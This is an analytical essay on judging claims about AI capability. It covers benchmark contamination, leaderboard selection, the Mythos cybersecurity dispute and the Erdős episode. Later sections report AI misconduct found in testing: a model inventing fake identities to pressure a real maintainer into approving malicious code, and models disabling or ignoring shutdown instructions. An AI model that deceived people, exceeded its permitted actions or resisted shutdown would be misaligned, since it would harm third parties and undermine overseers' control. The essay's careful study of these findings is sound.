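If a fifth of the questions leaked, a model that can work out 60% of them will score 68%, and a model that can work out 95% will score 96%. The leak adds 8 points to the weaker model's score but only 1 point to the stronger model's, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is. But most of the weaker model's score still comes from questions it can answer without help.

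Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing its questions, by training on similar problems and keeping whatever raises the score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The student learns some useful mathematics and some things that only help on the SAT, and the score doesn't separate the two.

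Finally, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average have been about 20 points too high. (If the versions really differed, part of the winner's lead would be real.)

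Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning by training a model on data from the Arena. Its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. The Arena's operators disputed the charge of unfairness and said that any developer was free to submit more versions. New votes after a model's release gradually remove the effect of luck from its rating, but not the effect of tuning, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

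### Measuring inflation with new questions

The direct way to measure all this is a fresh test, which earlier attention to the claim cannot have influenced. For a benchmark, researchers write new questions by the same method as the old ones, keep them private, and run the same models on both sets. If a model does worse on the new set, either its old score was inflated or the new questions are harder:

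inflation = model's drop − drop due to harder questions

Testing people who have seen neither the original test set nor the new one helps estimate how much of a model's drop in score comes from the new set being harder. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 80% while people fall from 95% to 91%. Difficulty probably explains about 4 points of the model's drop, which leaves 6 for contamination and tuning. A critic who attributed all 10 points to cheating would be exaggerating.

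The best-known early example involved ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had been the main benchmark in computer vision for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure, collecting new photographs from the same website and paying workers to check the labels. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

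The rankings suggest that years of attention had not inflated the scores, although these drops look like proof that it had. The order of the models hardly changed, and each gain on the old test went with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If researchers had mainly been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were chosen, leaving only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

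Results for language models were more mixed. GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new human-written problems in the same style, matched to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps and how often people answered correctly. Several families of models did systematically worse on GSM1k, by up to 8 percentage points. Models that could more easily reproduce the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop further, which suggests that some of those problems had leaked into their training data. Even so, the affected models solved many problems they could not have seen.

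The leading models of the time showed little or no drop on GSM1k, so they stayed at the top, although weaker models with similar scores could have changed places. This shows that the leaders could do the mathematics, as their scores had been cited to show. It does not prove that they had never seen the old problems. By the formula above, a model that can solve 95% of the problems loses only one point on a fresh test even if a fifth of the old ones had leaked.

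The same method works for games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old and the models contain a lot of information about it, so researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

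The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the higher figure does not mean that the model plays the sequel better. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, which allows a rough correction for difficulty. Their odds of winning are about 28 times the model's in the original and 35 times the model's in the sequel. The model may have done slightly worse because it did not know the sequel, but the drop is far smaller than one would expect if it had only memorised the original.

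### A contaminated coding benchmark

Coding benchmarks are especially easy to contaminate. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model has to write a change to the code that passes the project's tests. The problems and their solutions were already on the internet. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark because leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original solutions or other details from memory.

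OpenAI also found a fault that lowered scores. It audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might score only 84%. The best models were scoring around 81%. They might have solved nearly everything they could fairly be expected to solve, or they might have solved less and remembered the rest. Knowing only that the benchmark is contaminated is therefore not enough to tell whether 81% overstates or understates a model's skill.

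A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents a test to a model and carries out the model's actions. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to an EconoTimes report from October 2026, the foundation that runs the test recorded 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the provider. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure.

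OpenAI reported selectively, but both scores are accurate. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models on the same harness, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with a harness that suits it. OpenAI's choice of the more flattering result is a reason to stop using 99.9% to compare models, but not a reason to conclude that Astra cannot solve the puzzles, since it solved nearly all of them with the right harness.

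### Epoch's test on its own work

Even an accurate benchmark score may be weak evidence about work that the benchmark does not cover. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave these and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. No model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

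The test was a new round of one Epoch had published in October. Mantell and Stewart describe that earlier round, which had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The score is the share of the items on Epoch's grading list that the work satisfied.

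Two models can tie on the index and still differ by 17 points on these tasks, because they can reach the same average with different strengths. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering by 164 to 167. In another test from November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. So Epoch's result is a reason to prefer Fable for work like Epoch's, but a much weaker reason to think Fable is better in general.

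How a test is graded may also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, it would have a harder time scoring well with human graders. This is one commentator's impression, and nobody has shown that it explains the gap. Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points. A gap of 17 points would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

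The finding that no model met the standard on any task sounds like a verdict on whether AI progress is real. But the standard requires the work to satisfy every item on the list, and a model can improve a great deal before that happens. Suppose a task has 20 items and a model has the same independent chance of satisfying each:

| Chance of satisfying each item | Chance of satisfying all 20 |
|---|---|
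| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On these assumptions, a model at 82% would fail all 11 tasks about 81% of the time, and a model at 65% would almost always do so. Failing all 11 therefore barely distinguishes the two. Real items are not independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues at Epoch warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have satisfied the easier items.

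Some of the mistakes were serious. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly in one experiment that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, models still tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important results. Claiming that these models could replace Epoch's researchers would be an exaggeration, even if the claim were based on their benchmark scores.

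The choice of tasks also makes complete failure more likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop tasks as models learn to do them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look incapable. A critic who cites the lack of passes as evidence against progress would leave out a task that models had already passed.

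Other tests of paid work give more direct evidence of progress. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as what a professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects instead of 6. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models may not account for the whole increase. The agent still failed on most projects, but a rise this large on work judged by people is hard to explain as an artifact of the benchmark.

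### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Claims about mathematics have gone through the same cycle, with a clearer outcome. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

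Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The website listed a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. The claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems was false, but the smaller claim that it had found solutions Bloom had missed was true, and finding them is useful to mathematicians.

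Bloom's correction was a rebutting defeater for the claim about the ten problems, because the existing papers were direct evidence that GPT-5 had not been the first to solve them. It was only an undercutting defeater for the general claim that AI systems could solve important open problems, because it removed ten supposed examples without giving evidence that the claim was false. The correction spread widely as an example of AI hype, and some critics concluded from it that language models could only retrieve mathematics and not produce it, which Bloom had not shown.

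The mistake is some evidence about what GPT-5 could do in October 2025, because a company whose model could solve open problems would likely have had real examples to announce. It is hardly any evidence about later models. An employee eager to announce a breakthrough could easily misread the word "open" whether AI systems were a year away from proving major results or would never do so. The likelihood ratio of the mistake for that longer-term claim is therefore close to 1.

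AI systems proved major results within about a year. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) covers an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind modern particle physics. In the same month, November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions word of a proof made with Anthropic's Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but Mowshowitz had not yet looked into it. The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs both exist in Lean.

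Publicity does not affect a computer check of a proof, because the program accepts or rejects each step regardless of who announced the result or how many people repeated it. But a check would not have prevented the Erdős mistake, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and the solutions GPT-5 found could have been correct. The same mistake is unlikely with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than 160 years and would have noticed one.

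People also have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For the Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI appointed the physicists who affirmed the Lean version, and the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished at the time of Linford's report. Someone who distrusts OpenAI after the Erdős episode has reason to want other physicists to look at the statement, but no reason to doubt the steps the computer checked. The episode is a better reason for caution about claims that depend on the company's word. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, for instance, it mentioned that the model had already helped solve long-open problems, and "helped" could cover anything from finding a paper to writing the whole proof.

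### How old test results become claims about "AI"

Sceptical claims about AI can be exaggerated in the same way as enthusiastic ones. A researcher tests one model, finds that it fails, and writes in the abstract that "AI" cannot do the task. By the time anyone cites the paper, developers may have released several better models. To measure how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor screened 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields.

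For 12,668 of these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. They also estimated that in 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusions were about AI in general rather than the models tested.

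The gap has several causes. Some papers tested an old model, and some tested a cheaper version when the same company already offered a stronger one. Papers also omit details that affect the result. Among full papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. In a hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis without reasoning or web search, and report that language models fail at it. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and doctors and regulators start to cite it. This is the enthusiasts' error in reverse, because a result that may be right about GPT-4o mini is presented as true of AI in general.

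The main gap reported in *Frontier Lag*, 10.45 points, may itself be too large. Only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the researchers had run their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The estimated dates may have been too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were, or researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use good models. Either way, the typical paper lagged behind the best models, but a reader who repeats only the 10.45 figure may be overstating the gap.

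An illustration in the paper is weaker still. Gringras and Salahshoor multiply several factors, such as the loss from using a weaker model or removing its tools, and arrive at about 12% of what the best system could do. Like Chauhan's multipliers for AI scientists, the factors are not really independent, and four of them also include a change of model. The calculation also starts from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI abandoned. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the first two problems and offer the figure only as an example.

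They also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Their audit did not rerun any of the tests, so they do not know whether a better model would have succeeded. Dismissing a negative result because the model was old removes some evidence against AI's ability to do the task but provides none for it.

An older model's failure can still be weak evidence about what current models can do. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the best current model can diagnose a certain disease, and then learns that an older one failed. The older model might have had a 70% chance of failing if the current one can make the diagnosis, and a 98% chance if it cannot. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, so the reader's probability falls from 50% to 42%. A reader who took the abstract to be about all AI might have dropped to 5%, and should now go back up to 42%.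 Going above 50% would require a new test in which a current model made the diagnosis.

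## Red-team findings and viral demonstrations

A red team tests a system by trying to make it misbehave. It usually starts by asking whether a behaviour can happen at all, which one clear case is enough to show, whereas a benchmark measures how often a model succeeds at a fixed set of tasks. If the logs show a model deleting a file its user had told it to keep, the behaviour occurred under the conditions of that test, no matter how widely the story spreads.

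As the story spreads, people tend to add claims that a single case doesn't support: that the model does this often, that it does so for a particular reason, such as wanting to survive, or that it would cause serious harm outside the test.

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, a reader needs to know how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 attempts on average, testers who make 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and their screenshot will look as alarming as if it happened every time. A rare behaviour can still matter, because a million uses a day at the same rate would produce about 1,000 cases daily. To find the cause, testers have to change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. The danger depends largely on the model's surroundings, such as what it can access and what defences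 it meets.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates all of these. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge and found ten in which an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attempt failed, but it certainly occurred.

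Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate in this challenge could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because AISI had set the model a hacking task, given it internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI acknowledged that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. They are probably not the whole cause, because only one of the other models' 79 runs included such an action, if both counts cover the same runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the targets were real, which makes the incident more worrying than the same behaviour in a simulation.

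Publicity can also cause a test to be reported as an attack. In June 2026, posts claimed that Anthropic's Mythos had hacked the US National Security Agency. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the claim to a senator's remarks about an exercise in which the agency used the model to probe its own classified networks. This rebuts the claim of a breach, but the agency reportedly did find several weaknesses in its systems this way (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’*). It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the correction that Mythos had found nothing.

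### What Anthropic announced

The dispute over Mythos began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced an early version called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown, high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because attackers could use it too. It gave access to several large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could start fixing the flaws in their software.

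Finding a software flaw and turning it into a working attack, called an exploit, are separate skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its clearest comparison for writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. To assess how well the model finds flaws, Carlini and colleagues relied on flaws that nobody had reported before, because a model that finds a known flaw may only be remembering it.

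Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from documents it kept private. When it later releases a document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious or how many false alarms came with it.

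### Sorting the objections

Some critics objected that Anthropic stood to gain. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) noted that awe of the technology helps Anthropic's business and would make a stock market listing more attractive, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* made the charge in its title. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to trust Anthropic's word less, but it isn't evidence that its claims are false. It also gives little reason to doubt the flaws that maintainers had confirmed and patched, since the maintainers had no stake in Anthropic's sales.

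Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, made a more specific complaint in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She notes that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools, and that withholding the model prevented independent experts from validating Anthropic's claims. This too is an undercutting objection. A tool that raises 100 false alarms for every real flaw might still have found thousands of real flaws, but people would have to do most of the work of separating them from the false alarms.

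Anthropic's one figure on accuracy came from contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. These reports may have been better than the rest, because Anthropic's process has another copy of the model screen out minor flaws and then passes the most severe-looking ones to human reviewers. That is a bigger problem than the sample size, which critics complained was too small to support claims about thousands of flaws. A random sample of 198 would have a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The figure also measures agreement about severity, not how often the model raised false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the published successes a "highlight reel" and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often the model had flagged sound code.

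A third group of critics tried to reproduce the results. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap open-weight models the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to hunt for software flaws, so he had a commercial interest as well. His experiment is evidence against the claim that only Mythos could recognise these flaws. It is much weaker evidence that the small models could find them on their own, because they saw short pieces of code and received hints, as a reply in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected.

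A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noticed another weakness. In Fort's test, the models flagged the flawed code 18 times out of 18, but they also flagged sound code 12 times out of 18. At those rates, an alarm is only 1.5 times as likely for flawed code as for sound code. If one piece of code in 1,000 had a serious flaw, scanning 1,000 pieces would produce one real finding and about 666 false alarms.

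Fort replied that critics had confused this small experiment with AISLE's full system, which had found new flaws in well-tested software. AISLE reported that the system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD, an operating system that featured in Anthropic's launch, after Anthropic had finished scanning it. If so, Mythos had missed flaws that another system could find. That would rebut a claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, but it would not show that Mythos was no better than earlier models. Despite its title, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described the replications as a challenge to Mythos's exclusivity, not to its overall performance.

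Finally, public databases contained few records of the claimed flaws. In April, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found 75 official vulnerability records that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 credited its researchers, and only one named Project Glasswing. But most of the claimed flaws were still secret while maintainers worked on them, so even a true claim would have left few records. The search was therefore a reason to wait for more records, but almost no reason to think the flaws did not exist.

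### What later evidence settled

AISI's own tests answered much of the objection about motive because they did not rely on Anthropic's claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

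These results are weaker evidence about danger because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, which finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts and a second exercise, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten.

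The difference between versions partly explains why some critics said Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, several tests had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a stronger one. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so they could not show much of a gap.

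Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. The stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Together with the Firefox result, this is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. Fort's experiment does not contradict this, because recognising a flaw in code does not require building an attack.

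It was much less clear whether Mythos was also a large advance in finding flaws. Reports of high and critical flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic announced in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast. But the partners had also received a lot of free computing. If an organisation spends three times as much on searching with an equally good tool, it may find about three times as many flaws. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give an older model the same code and budget, and Epoch AI found no such comparison.

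Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software. Only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools had. The model may have been no better than those tools, or they may have left it little to find. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* adds that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 serious flaws, so AI's ability to find them was not new in April.

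Some sceptics went further than this evidence allows. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), posted three days before Epoch AI's review, complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically until everyone believed Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, "Which is just not true." The complaint about the press may well be fair, and the post was right that Anthropic was withholding details outsiders needed. But the public evidence supported only the weaker conclusion that nobody had shown Mythos to be better. Epoch AI thought the model's clearest advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

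The second of those advantages soon looked doubtful. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has reported. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but they also know better than a contractor whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Most likely, Anthropic exaggerated when it claimed "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", and many of the flaws were real but less serious than advertised.

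Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were genuine, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This comparison is less damaging than it looks because Anthropic can withdraw a mistaken report in a day, while a maintainer may need months to fix a real flaw. Withdrawals made up 55% of the closed cases but only 9% of the ledger, and their final share depends on the 2,096 reports that were still open. Garrity's statement that only 0.8% of findings had been fixed has a similar problem, because its denominator of 26,153 includes every suspicion that Claude had raised, even those that nobody had yet checked.

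According to Anthropic, there were 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. This partly answers Khlaaf's question about false alarms. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate reflects the firms' judgments, not the maintainers', and includes flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. The rate also doesn't cover the unreviewed candidates, which could include a higher share of false alarms. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

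Patches had become much more common. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted a count of 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported. By November, the count was 629 out of 5,087, with 733 public advisories. The objection that almost nothing was traceable was accurate in April but no longer was by November. Khlaaf's request for a comparison with other tools still applied, because patches show that the flaws were real but not that only a model like Mythos could have found them.

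In October, Anthropic also loosened its restrictions by expanding a programme through which security professionals could apply for access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos. That is not evidence that the April warning was false. Wider access may be less dangerous once defenders have had time to patch their software and developers have built better filters, even if the model is just as capable.

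### Models that resisted shutdown

The Mythos dispute was mainly about how large an ability was, whereas an earlier dispute was about why a behaviour happened. In May 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The finding went viral, often as a story about an AI that wanted to stay alive.

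Palisade gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the shutdown and carried on. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still did so in 7 of 100. The runs show roughly how often o3 disabled the shutdown in this setting, but they do not establish that it cared about its survival, because finishing the problems also required the computer to stay on.

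Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, tested the explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's setup and found that the model was treating the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then made it explicit in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In another version, the shutdown came after the problems were finished, and the models always complied.

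Changing the instructions could distinguish misunderstanding from a desire to keep running, because the two explanations predict different results. Suppose the models had a 90% chance of complying fully with the clearer instructions if they had misunderstood their priorities, and a 30% chance if they wanted to keep running. Full compliance would then favour misunderstanding by a likelihood ratio of 3, and someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of misunderstanding to 75%. Tracing every headline back to Palisade's original posts could not have distinguished them, because the headlines would have had the same source either way.

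The version with the late shutdown is probably the better test of self-preservation. A model with a weak wish to survive might still obey a direct order, so obedience to a clearer instruction does not rule out the wish. Once the problems are finished, however, a model's only reason to resist shutdown would be to keep running, and the models still let the computer shut down. But seeing no resistance does not prove that it cannot happen. A model that resisted 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all of 100 runs.

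Palisade replied with a much larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models with many versions of the instructions. Stronger and clearer instructions made a large difference, as the Google DeepMind researchers would have expected. But some models still interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials when explicitly instructed not to. Models also obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

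These results make it hard to attribute every case to ambiguity, but they don't support the claim that the models were trying to survive. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks could also teach them to work around obstacles, including an off switch. Such a model would have no wish to live, but it would still be a serious problem for its operators if it ignored a clear order to stop. The viral claim about motive was poorly supported, but a much larger test supported the narrower claim that some models sometimes disregard shutdown instructions.

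### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, offers the best criticism of how researchers interpret such behaviour, and its argument does not depend on how famous the results became. It compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Many people took this as an invented name, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

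Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that scheming research risks the same mistakes. They want researchers to state hypotheses in advance, include control conditions and be careful with words such as "wants" or "deceives". For o3, that would mean accepting the 79 runs and also testing what the model does when the same obstacle has nothing to do with shutdown, or when it has nothing left to finish. The Google DeepMind reanalysis included one such control, and the result gave readers good reason to change their view of the cause.

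One reply is that anecdotes have a legitimate use in safety testing. An engineer who sees a brake fail once knows that it can fail, and should warn others without waiting for a controlled trial. This is a good defence of publishing the first Palisade result, but not of the headlines about survival, which added a claim about why the behaviour occurred.

Another reply is that researchers can study AI models in ways that were impossible with apes. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one sentence of its instructions and read its written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Palisade's later trials address much of the complaint about anecdotes but less of the complaint about theory, since even a precisely measured rate of interference could have several explanations.

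The analogy is also weaker for claims about danger. The ape researchers wanted to know whether a chimpanzee understood language, so a sign copied from a teacher did not count as evidence. In the AISI incident, a real maintainer came under pressure from invented people, whether or not Mythos 5 had anything like an intention to deceive. The cause still matters for preventing similar incidents, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misread its task, while one that has learned to get around obstacles may need different training.

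## Arguments about catastrophic risk

Researchers can rerun a test in which a model disabled its off switch, but nobody can test whether AI will kill everyone. People who think this might happen must rely on arguments, which most of the public hears second-hand.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff express fears in private that they tone down for the press. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. He thought that companies could still coordinate, but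 that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that the thread had 169 million views within five days.

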